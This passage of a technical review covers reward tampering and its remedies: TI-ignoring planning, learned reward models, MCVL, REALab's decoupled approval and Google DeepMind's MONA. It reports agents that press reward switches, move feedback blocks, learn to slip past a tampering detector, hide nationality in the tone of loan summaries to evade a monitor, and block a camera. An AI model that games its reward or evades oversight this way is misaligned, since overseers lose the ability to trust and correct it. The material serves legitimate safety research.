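Recent papers describe other ways learning can fall short. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant's confidence in a goal inferred from a person's actions can be limited, even when the person acts perfectly, if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for some other goal. Suppose the true goal has one best action, the rival goal has that action and one more, and the person picks at random among the best actions. An assistant that starts by considering the two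 goals equally likely and sees the shared action can raise its belief in the true goal only to 2/3. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that modifies itself could damage its own ability to learn from corrections. If it drops concepts such as consent or deception because they don't help it earn reward, later corrections that depend on those concepts look like noise to it. The argument is mainly theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems.

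Everitt and colleagues answer the objection by combining uninfluenceable learning with TI-ignoring planning about the learning process itself. At each step, the agent plans as if its current process for learning from people will stay in place until the end of the run, so it has no incentive to stop anyone from replacing that process. If the agent begins to misread corrections, people can install a process that always outputs the current reward function. This turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring planner, whose reward function they can then change by hand.

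Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The combined agent could rig its process, because its actions may affect which process it has later. But it ignores those effects when it plans, just as an agent using current-reward-function optimization ignores the rewards that a future function would give.

The replacement has to take effect without the agent's agreement. If it arrives as one more piece of data, a machine with Carey's sign error will interpret it and carry on as before. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The machine should have no incentive to remove or damage the module and some small incentive to keep it. A TI-ignoring planner would not remove the module to avoid correction, but it has no incentive to keep it either,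 as with the shutdown button.

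## Reward models learned from experience that tampering can corrupt

A planner can score predicted futures with its current reward function only if it can apply that function to states it has never visited. Everitt and colleagues call this query access. It is easy to provide when the reward function is a computer program, because the planner can run it on each simulated state. The program's inputs have to match the way the agent represents the world, so designers may need to train the reward function on the agent's own representation or define it in terms of observations. Query access can also speed up learning, since the agent has to learn how the world works but doesn't have to learn what earns reward.

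Most learning agents don't have access to their reward function. They receive a number after each step, and those that plan often fit a reward model to these numbers alongside their model of the world. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents with learned reward functions, proposed using the reward model inside the planner's search. The agent could then discover and reject unacceptable outcomes while planning, and could ask people about outcomes before they happened. This was also expected to protect against tampering, since the planner would evaluate every future with its current reward model. These benefits require the reward model to be accurate for actions the agent never takes.

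### One accident with the switch

Everitt and colleagues warn that planning with a learned reward model can look "deceptively similar" to current-reward-function optimization. There is no reason for the current reward function to give tampering a high score, but a model learned from the rewards the agent has received may well do so once some of those rewards have resulted from tampering.

In the ten-step example, pressing a switch changes the reward for having a rock in the goal area from −1 to +10 per step. Suppose the agent can't query the reward function and has to learn it. During its first runs it never touches the switch, so it learns that diamonds give +1 and rocks give −1. If its reward model ignores the switch, the plan of pressing the switch and fetching a rock scores 7 × (−1) = −7, as it would with the real function.

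Then the agent accidentally bumps into the switch while a rock is in place, and it receives +10. A good reward model will learn, perhaps after a few repetitions, that rocks give +10 when the switch is on. The same plan now scores 70, compared with 8 for fetching the diamond. The planner still scores every future with its present model and never reads the altered reward program. It presses the switch because its model correctly predicts how much reward would follow. Improving the model's accuracy would not help, since an accurate model of observed reward also accurately predicts the reward from tampering.

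A model that can't represent the switch goes wrong differently, by mixing tampered rewards with honest ones. Suppose the agent has nine honest experiences of a rock in the goal area, each with a reward of −1, and one tampered experience with a reward of +10. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the ten rewards, 0.1, so one tampered experience has made rocks slightly desirable. A second would raise the average to 1, and the agent would value rocks as much as diamonds even with the switch off.

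### The expert and the fool

Tampering can also corrupt a reward model that learns from people. Everitt and colleagues add two people to the rocks-and-diamonds board, an expert and a fool. Before each run, the user's values for diamonds and for rocks are each set randomly to +1 or −1. The expert tells the agent the correct values, while the fool always answers +1 for both. The agent has a naive reward model, which treats all feedback as correct.

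Suppose one diamond and one rock are within reach, and the two people are equally close. An agent that asks the expert will collect only the objects worth +1, which is one object on average, while an agent that asks the fool will collect both objects.

| Whom the agent asks | Average reward it observes per step | Average intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1 | 1 |
| The fool | 2 | 0 |

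An agent that maximizes observed reward therefore goes to the fool. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an AI that runs a city based on feedback that residents submit through a website. The AI discovers that it can submit feedback itself, and it approves all its own actions, including submitting that feedback.

Designers can apply current-reward-function optimization here by having the planner score futures with whatever its reward model has inferred so far. Everitt and colleagues find it much easier to choose between the two kinds of planner in this setting. A TI-considering planner tries to preserve its current reward function, but a reward model is supposed to change as people give feedback, so this planner has an incentive to control the feedback that a TI-ignoring planner lacks.

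The TI-ignoring planner has no reason to visit either the fool or the expert. Before it gets any feedback, its reward model gives every object a value of 0. If the planner happened to walk into the fool, its reward model would update to match the fool's answer, and it would start collecting everything. Scoring futures with the current reward model removes the incentive to seek out misleading data, but it doesn't protect against misleading data the agent comes across by accident.

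### A utility function that something else keeps editing

Abram Demski and Steven Byrnes discussed whether a planner with a learned predictor still counts as one of Dewey's observation-utility maximizers, which score predicted histories with their own utility function. The design they discussed, from Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model*, has a planner, a learned world model and a learned value function that estimates how good a situation or plan is. Separate code calculates rewards, and a learning algorithm uses them to keep adjusting the value function, even after deployment.

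A value function, unlike a reward function, accounts for future reward. Demski gave the example of an agent rewarded for being high up. At the top of a slide, its reward is high but the value is low, because the agent will soon be at the bottom.

Demski held that the planner should have direct access to the reward function, and that learning it is likely to cause problems. Byrnes replied that direct access isn't possible in a complicated world. For example, the reward may depend on whether a person will be pleased with the result, which the planner can only predict. He also thought the design still fitted Dewey's scheme, because the planner judges each predicted future with its current value function. The value function serves as the utility function, and the reward code is an outside process that edits it from time to time. Such an agent might come to want its reward signal, as some people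 are hedonists, but it has no automatic incentive to seize it.

Demski accepted this account but still thought the situation was a mess, because it is hard to see what evidence could rule out the hypothesis that reward itself is what matters. He conceded that writing the reward function by hand is also likely to cause problems, and he was reluctant to treat rewards as the only kind of feedback people could give.

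Byrnes's own post supports this worry. A value function that assigns high value to the reward signal itself is consistent with every reward the agent has ever received. Likewise, an agent punished for lying could learn to dislike either lying or getting caught. After an unexpected reward, the learning algorithm raises the value of whatever it identifies as the cause, and it can identify the wrong one. Byrnes compares this to a mistake by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, when she was coming down with the flu.

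Whether the planner behaves like a reward maximizer therefore depends on what its value function favours, which can change with each new reward. The agent may have valued only diamonds before the accident with the switch. Afterwards, the algorithm might credit the rock, the switch or the reward signal for the +10. The term "observation-utility maximizer" describes how the agent plans, but the next update to its value function could still make tampering attractive.

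The agent may also interfere with the editing. Byrnes points out that people do this all the time, for example by leaving their phone across the room so they are less tempted to look at it. An agent that understood its own learning could similarly avoid experiences that would change its values. It would have the same incentive to do so whether its current values were worth protecting or mistaken.

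### Learning to count rocks and diamonds

One way to avoid the problem is never to learn the reward numbers. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter reported a small test of this idea in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 DeepMind post. The test borrowed from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which words on the board state some of the rules and the player can change those rules by pushing the words. On their board, the words determined whether diamonds or rocks earned reward. The user wanted diamonds, and diamonds initially earned the reward, but there were more rocks. An agent could therefore get the most reward by first pushing the reward word and then collecting rocks.

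The safer agent learned two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. It maximized whichever one the current reward setting selected. Pushing the word would change the reward the agent received but wouldn't put any more diamonds in the goal area, so the value function for diamonds gave the agent no reason to push it.

A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward. The agent with two value functions did not tamper with the word and did much better at collecting diamonds. A developer who compared the agents only by their rewards would have picked the one that tampered.

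This agent did not plan with an explicit world model, so the result suggests that the principle can work in agents that learn only value functions. However, designers have to know in advance which quantities might matter and give the agent a count of each. That is easy with two kinds of object on a board, but most tasks don't come with a list of such quantities. The agent also has no special protection against accidents, so if it pushed the word while doing something else, it would switch to the value function for rocks.

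Everitt and colleagues thought that designers could convert most planning agents to current-reward-function optimization fairly easily, but that agents without a world model might be harder to convert. They expected the next step to be practical algorithms that work at larger scale.

### Deciding which experiences to learn from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents an algorithm, MCVL, for agents that receive only reward numbers. MCVL treats learning from a new experience as a possible change to the agent's values. Before the agent learns from the experience, MCVL predicts how the agent would behave afterwards and evaluates that behaviour by the agent's present values.

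MCVL works with agents that keep their past experiences in a store, called a replay buffer, and train on random samples from it. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent also has a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the reward for one step, and a value function $Q_\theta$, which predicts the total from some step onwards. Together they estimate how good a course of events is:

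$$\hat{G}_n = R_\psi(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R_\psi(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_\psi(s_{n-1}, a_{n-1}) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n)$$

The reward model scores the first $n$ steps, the value function estimates everything after them, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When a new experience arrives, MCVL does the following:

1. It compares the reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, the experience goes straight into the buffer.
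2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent's networks and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer, while the other also trains on the new experience.
3. It simulates both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the estimator above, which stays frozen at its present settings.
4. It admits the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.
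5. The real agent then trains on the buffer as usual, and so does its reward model.

Suppose an agent on the rocks-and-diamonds board has learned that rocks give −1. It presses the switch while exploring and then gets +10 for a rock. The reward is far from the prediction, so MCVL checks the experience. One copy of the agent learns from it and starts to fetch rocks, while the other doesn't and continues to fetch diamonds. The frozen estimator still predicts −1 for rocks, so the rock-fetching copy scores lower. MCVL then discards the experience, and the agent doesn't learn to repeat the accident.

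A surprising reward can also be genuine. If the agent discovered a shorter way to bring in diamonds, the copy that learned from this experience would bring them in sooner and score higher under the current estimator, so MCVL would accept the experience and the agent would improve.

The comparison resembles Schmidhuber's rule for the Gödel machine, which evaluates a rewrite of itself with its current utility function. MCVL uses estimates instead of proofs, and it tests data instead of code. It also resembles TI-considering planning, because it predicts how a change in the agent's values would alter its later behaviour. But the ordinary learning algorithm still chooses the agent's actions, and MCVL only determines which data that algorithm may learn from.

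Each check takes a lot of computation because MCVL simulates two futures. With the standard settings for the small gridworlds, it trains each of the two copies for 5,000 updates, then runs each policy 20 times for 30 steps. A single check therefore takes 10,000 updates and 1,200 simulated steps.

### How large a loss can slip through

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the estimator's accuracy. Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the expected total of intended reward under policy $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the estimate that MCVL calculates. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for either of the policies under comparison. Let $\pi^+$ be the policy that learned from the new experience and $\pi^0$ the one that did not. Then:

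- If $J^*(\pi^+) < J^*(\pi^0) - 2\varepsilon$, MCVL rejects the experience.
- If learning from the experience would improve the intended total by $2\varepsilon$ or more, MCVL admits it.
- If MCVL admits the experience, $J^*(\pi^+)$ is at most $2\varepsilon$ below $J^*(\pi^0)$.

The factor of 2 appears because the estimator can be wrong about both policies. In the worst case, it overrates the harmful policy by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the other by $\varepsilon$. If the true gap is more than $2\varepsilon$, these errors can't reverse the ranking.

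The size of $\varepsilon$ depends on the reward model's largest error, $\varepsilon_R$, and the value function's largest error, $\varepsilon_Q$. If the simulation follows the world's true rules and averages over enough runs,

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q$$

The bound on $\varepsilon$ includes the reward model's error once for each simulated step, with less weight on later steps, and the value function's error once, at the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward error of 0.1, a value error of 2 and one simulated step, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, so MCVL is sure to reject any experience that would cause a true loss of more than 3.8.

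| Simulated steps | Part from reward model | Part from value function | MCVL surely rejects losses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 2.1 |

Longer simulations help here because they rely less on the value function, which has the larger error. They can't bring the threshold below 2, since the reward model's errors add up to 1 over an endless run. If the value function's error were less than 1, longer simulations would make the bound worse. Opryshko and colleagues expect the value function to have the larger error in practice, because it has not been trained on the policies that MCVL is comparing.

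These thresholds are large. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent can earn at most 10 with this discount factor, so with ten simulated steps, a loss of over a quarter of that maximum could go undetected. The actual errors probably matter less than the bound suggests, because the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting states, so many of its errors will cancel.

The guarantee also assumes much of what designers would like to establish, because the reward error is the largest difference from the *intended* reward in any state, including states in which the agent has tampered. Clean starting data may lead the model to ignore a switch that nobody presses in that data, but doesn't ensure this. And the guarantee covers only one decision at a time. The agent keeps training its estimator, so a long series of admitted experiences could cause a larger total loss than any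 one of them.

### Seven tasks with a flaw in the reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. In each task, the agent could get reward for behaviour that did not count towards the intended goal. Three of the gridworlds came from earlier research and already contained such a flaw. The researchers designed the fourth, a box-moving task, and added flaws to three standard robot simulations.

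| Task | Flaw in the observed reward |
|---|---|
| Box moving | A cell gives +5, but collecting it repeatedly moves the box down instead of up |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is there, which is half the time |
| Tomato watering | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and diamonds | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
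| Reacher, a robot arm | Keeping the end of the arm in one small region for 15 steps gives +50 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Hard contact with the ground at speed gives a bonus, imitating an overloaded motion sensor |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Running fast with the front end very low gives a bonus, imitating a faulty speed sensor |

Every agent needed some clean experience first, because otherwise the reward model couldn't distinguish progress on the task from exploiting the flaw. The researchers built versions of the gridworlds without the flaw. The robots could start in the flawed version, because random movements were very unlikely to trigger the bonuses. This starting data contained only observed rewards, so it did not include the intended reward for states where the two differ.

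The researchers compared MCVL with the same learning algorithm running without it, an "oracle" agent that trained on the true reward, and an agent that stopped learning after the clean data. For each task, they repeated the training ten times with different random seeds.

The ordinary algorithms exploited the flaws. The MCVL agents never saw the true reward, but by the end they performed the intended task comparably to the oracle in all seven tasks. Their average in HalfCheetah was slightly below the oracle's but within the margin of error, and Opryshko and colleagues suggest that MCVL may have rejected some legitimate experiences in that task. In the robot tasks, the MCVL agents did much better than the agent that had stopped learning, so they had improved on what they could do at the start.

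In another version of the box task, the +5 cell was a surprise but didn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL admitted all the experiences, and the agent learned the best policy.

A common alternative is to penalize an agent for departing from the behaviour of a trusted policy. A strong penalty prevents the agent from exploiting a flaw, but it can also prevent legitimate improvement. Opryshko and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favour the oracle's policy over both the trusted policy and the one that exploited the flaw. In rocks and diamonds, they found none for any of the ten seeds with any combination of two measures of difference and two ways of deriving the policies. In the absent-supervisor task, a suitable penalty existed for all ten seeds with one way of deriving the policies, and for four or five with the other. The comparison did not test how well agents would learn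 with such a penalty.

### Where the protection comes from

To find out how much the check contributes, the researchers removed it and froze the reward model after training it on the clean data. The agent kept training its policy and value function, using only rewards from the frozen model. This simpler design matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks. In those tasks, the reward model had already learned enough from the clean data, and most of the benefit came from keeping it from learning the tampered rewards.

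The absent-supervisor task was one of the two exceptions. The supervisor was always present in the safe version, so the reward model had never been trained on a state without one. When the researchers froze the reward model, true performance fell sharply, and nine of the ten runs ended below the oracle's worst run. With MCVL, performance stayed at the oracle's level. The frozen model also failed in tomato watering, but that comparison is unfair because only MCVL had a special transition model there.

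Freezing the reward model was also riskier in the ant task, even though average performance matched the oracle's. In one run, the policy found errors in the frozen model and drove the predicted reward far above what it could actually earn, while its true performance collapsed. Freezing prevents the reward model from learning from tampered data, but the agent can still exploit errors already in the model.

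Looking far enough ahead was essential. In the box task, comparing the policy before and after a single training update did not reliably prevent the agent from exploiting the flaw, because one update hardly changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changes, the value function and reward model have already learned to rate the new behaviour highly. Training the copies for many updates shows what behaviour the experience leads to while the present estimator can still rate it poorly.

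Two simpler ways of handling suspicious experiences also did worse in the box task. Discarding every experience with a surprising reward threw away useful information, and the agent never reached the best policy. Giving rejected experiences a large negative reward made later checks less reliable, because the copies also trained on those experiences and no longer learned the harmful behaviour that the check was meant to detect.

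MCVL needed only a little clean data to avoid the flaw in the box task. Without any, it performed no better than the ordinary algorithm. With 100 training steps on the safe version, some runs avoided the flaw, and with 300 steps all of them did, although most had not yet learned the best policy for that version.

The tomato-watering environment shows why MCVL also needs a suitable world model. The bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, so a model that predicts what the agent will see predicts a perfect garden. MCVL worked only when the researchers gave it a transition model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person wearing a virtual-reality headset who still knows where their body is. MCVL's check does not solve the problem of getting a world model to represent the world behind the sensors.

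An inexact world model is enough if it ranks the two policies correctly. In the box task, the researchers replaced the true rules with a small neural network trained on 50 episodes of random actions, and MCVL still reached the oracle's performance. In all the other tasks, they simulated the policies with the true dynamics. It remains open whether the method would work with a learned model of a robot's body.

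### Failures and limits

Opryshko and colleagues describe several failures from their early experiments. When the simulations were too short, a policy that sat still and exploited the flaw could outscore one that had to cross low-reward states to reach its goal. When they trained only one copy and compared it with the current policy, the copy sometimes scored higher only because it had trained for longer. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the agent could not remove a rock it had pushed into the goal area. Comparisons that started after such a push always gave the same result, so the researchers started the simulations from the beginning of the run.

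Detection also became less reliable as the task moved further from the clean data. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, but the networks predicted rewards for the new images that were far from the true ones. Removing two walls to open another route had a similar effect.

MCVL also slows down training, because it trains two copies for every experience it checks. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 times as long for the arm, 3.0 times for the ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. These figures already include the time saved by checking only experiences with surprising rewards. This selective checking is risky, because an experience in which tampering raises the reward by less than the threshold goes into the buffer unchecked.

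The method gives no protection when the reward model already gives high reward to the unwanted behavior. In the boat-racing game described earlier, for example, the starting data could train the reward model to reward hitting green blocks. The copy that hit more of them would then score higher, and MCVL would admit the experience. Opryshko and colleagues therefore present the method as a complement to better reward design.

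A mistaken starting function may also be hard to correct. Suppose the clean data wrongly taught the agent that rocks give +1, and the designers then change the reward for rocks to −1. The new reward is surprising, so MCVL checks it. The copy that learns from the correction stops fetching rocks, and the current estimator scores it lower, so MCVL discards the correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor initial estimator can entrench bad preferences. Like a TI-considering planner, MCVL evaluates a change by the agent's current values, whether the change comes from tampering or the designers. To correct the agent, the designers would have to bypass the check or retrain the estimator directly.

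## Training policies on present approval instead of later reward

Many agents, including those built on language models, are trained policies. A network receives an observation and outputs an action, and no separate planner compares predicted futures. Designers can't make such an agent score its plans with the current reward function, because it has no explicit score to replace, but they can change the signal that trains it.

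In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal includes rewards that arrive after the action. If an action leads to a corrupted reward program, the inflated rewards count in the action's favour, and training makes it more likely. Designers can instead have an overseer (a person or another program) judge at the time of the action how good its consequences will be, and train the agent on that judgement. As in current-reward-function optimization, the predicted future is evaluated by a present standard, and later rewards don't count. Here, though, the overseer makes the predictions instead of the planner.

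### Feedback stored in movable blocks

The overseer's judgement still has to reach the agent through some channel, and the agent may be able to interfere with that channel. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D simulator built to study this problem. The agent collects apples, and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts every later reading.

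The blocks are a crude stand-in for a human supervisor whose opinions the agent can influence, but they let researchers measure tampering directly, as the gap between the number the overseer wrote and the number the agent read. The researchers judge the agent's performance by the apples it collects.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first. An agent trained on observed reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them to new places.

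### Asking about an action the agent may not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a small change to training. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, $a$, and asks the overseer about the other, $k$. Training then adjusts the probability of $k$ based on the overseer's judgment.

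The overseer takes long-term consequences into account when giving the approval $\delta(s,k)$, so the agent only has to maximize approval one step at a time. If the agent's action leads to a state $s'$ that shifts the approval reading by $c_{s'}$, the agent observes $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.

One of their examples has two actions. The honest action has an approval of 1. The tampering action has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the reading. Suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time:

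| Action the overseer judges | Average reading if the agent carries out that same action | Average reading if it carries out an independent one |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

When the agent asks about the same action it takes, tampering looks better than the honest action by 9. When the action it asks about is independent of the action it takes, tampering inflates both readings equally, so the honest action stays ahead by 1. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the readings in the last column would be 10 and 9, which is the same gap.

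The general proof concerns policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust a network's weights $\theta$ to make well-rated actions more likely. The update is proportional to

$$\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where the gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make $k$ more likely.

1. The average update splits into a part with the true approval and a part with the distortion $c_{s'}$.
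2. The distortion depends on $a$ and the gradient depends on $k$. The agent sampled these independently, so the average of their product is the product of their averages.
3. The average gradient is zero. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so a uniform push on every action cancels out.
4. The distortion part therefore vanishes, leaving the update that the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval.

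This is a statement about averages, and a single update can still push in the wrong direction.

Independence at each step wasn't enough for Q-learning. The policy changes during training, and when it favours tampering, the agent both tampers more often and asks about tampering more often. Over the whole run, questions about tampering therefore coincide with inflated readings. Uesato and colleagues corrected this by making larger updates for actions that the agent rarely asks about. In the two-action example, the corrected algorithm favoured the honest action for more than 80% of the steps in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15 runs, and the version without decoupling did so in none.

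The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every action by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own feedback. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that flattery is helpful. This would raise the user's approval of flattery but not of other actions. Decoupling doesn't prevent this kind of tampering. The overseer also has to judge actions whose results nobody will see, which may be harder for people than judging what the agent did.

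### How much decoupling added

The apple-collecting experiments gave these results:

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Observed reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
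| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row could gain nothing from the blocks, so its 6% is the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, but most of the improvement over observed reward came from approval alone. Agents trained to maximize approval one step at a time didn't go looking for the blocks, but they used them when an apple happened to lie nearby. Decoupling reduced this use. In a second task, where the researchers had trained the overseer to avoid tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

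The detector in the second row had caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen. An agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The overseer in these experiments was a network that had learned the task from true rewards, so the results don't show whether people could give approval that good. The blocks also play no part in collecting apples, so Kumar and colleagues had to place them close enough to the apples for agents to discover tampering. Since a pair of blocks can carry only one number, the researchers could not use the platform to test current-reward-function optimization, which would need to transmit far more information.

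### The MONA objective

Decoupled approval stops an action from being reinforced because it corrupted its own feedback. But an agent can also prepare a deception over several steps, none of which looks harmful or earns reward by itself. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking and propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval as a remedy.

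Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and the expected sum of all later ones. MONA replaces that sum with a single judgement, so that the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ earns

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may take any amount of time and ask the agent to explain itself, but must not base the estimate on what happened afterwards. To implement MONA, engineers cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval $r^{A}$ to each step's reward and train with a standard algorithm.

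An ordinary agent's current action affects its utility through later states and rewards. MONA removes these paths, so the agent has no incentive to set up a deception to gain reward later. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, so designers still face single-step hacking. According to *MONA*, this is likely to be easier to detect than multi-step hacking and usually less dangerous.

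### Easy tests and coded summaries

Two of the three experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. The ordinary and MONA agents received identical rewards at each step. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Over ten runs, ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivially easy, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA agents got less observed reward, but their code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because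 it was otherwise too good at these problems to show any improvement.

The second task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first summarized the application, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

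The ordinary agents exceeded that limit while receiving almost no penalties. They had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher, one summary described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary described the same figures as leaving an "extremely low margin". Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agents' scores, confirming that their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the swap did not affect their scores.

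### Blocking the camera

The third experiment is a gridworld in which the agent can tamper with a sensor over a longer series of steps. The four-by-four board contains two boxes, and there is a hole in the bottom left corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in.

The agent gets +1 for every box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at each step. It can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the blocking box for a second +1. The intended reward function gives +1 for the first box to enter the hole and −1 for the second.

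Suppose, for illustration, that the honest route takes 5 steps and the tampering route takes 12:

| Route | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| One box, camera clear | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Camera blocked, two boxes | 2 − 0.12 = 1.88 | 1 − 1 − 0.12 = −0.12 |

An ordinary agent learns to block the camera because training eventually credits the second +1 to the push that blocked it. In the MONA version, the approval for a step is the reward that someone doing the job as intended would go on to collect from the resulting position. A step towards the hole leaves four more steps, so it scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. If a step towards the camera leaves six more steps, it scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. Neither score includes the extra reward for a second box, so the agent goes to the hole.

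The margin in this example is only 0.02, which suggests why errors in the approval can matter so much. The researchers added random noise to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized a single step did the job properly. With very noisy approval, it needed to look further ahead to do the job well, but looking too far ahead brought the tampering back. The agent still did well without tampering in a range between the two, but designers of a real system wouldn't know where that range ended. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could safely look further ahead.

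The researchers also trained neural networks on this board with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from their released data. The ordinary agent tampered in 91.5% of episodes and did the job as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never tampered and did the job as intended in 99.9%. In the original paper, one of three ordinary training runs never learned to tamper.

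To test whether MONA worked only because its agents never discovered that they could block the camera, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked it. Under MONA, the policy stopped doing this and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch had taken.

This training does not guarantee that an agent won't tamper. A myopic agent may still block the camera by accident, or because the move looks good for some other reason, and then exploit the blocked camera once the payoff is near.

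### Plans the overseer cannot foresee

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have given it a low score, so a MONA agent would have learned not to play it. The method gives up good plans that people can't understand in order to avoid bad ones.

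A planner that scores futures with its present reward function could still find a surprising move, because it searches far ahead by itself. But it relies on that function being right even in strange futures, which is a safe assumption in Go but rarely elsewhere.

A MONA agent can still do better than the overseer. *MONA* proves that if the approval correctly gives the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best next action at every step instead of copying the expert's choice. If the approval gives the value of continuing optimally, the agent is optimal. These results measure performance by the specified reward and assume perfect optimization.

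In January 2025, MONA's developers advised against using it on the systems of the time. They intended it for much more capable systems and thought people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in existing ones before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

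### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection weakens as approval depends more on results. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, so the experiments mostly used a looser rule in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the whole plan run and approves whatever earned a high reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

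Some intermediate options are less safe than they look. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to coordinate with the copy by again encoding nationality in the tone of the summary. A prediction market could fail similarly. Traders who noticed the code would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high.

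Approval that ignores results has the opposite weakness, because it can favor actions that look good but don't work. In the discussion under the *MONA* announcement, one commenter worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn to impress its judges instead of completing tasks. In reply, someone suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicked on a restaurant's menu when it should have booked a table, the overseer could then approve of going back. This person expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

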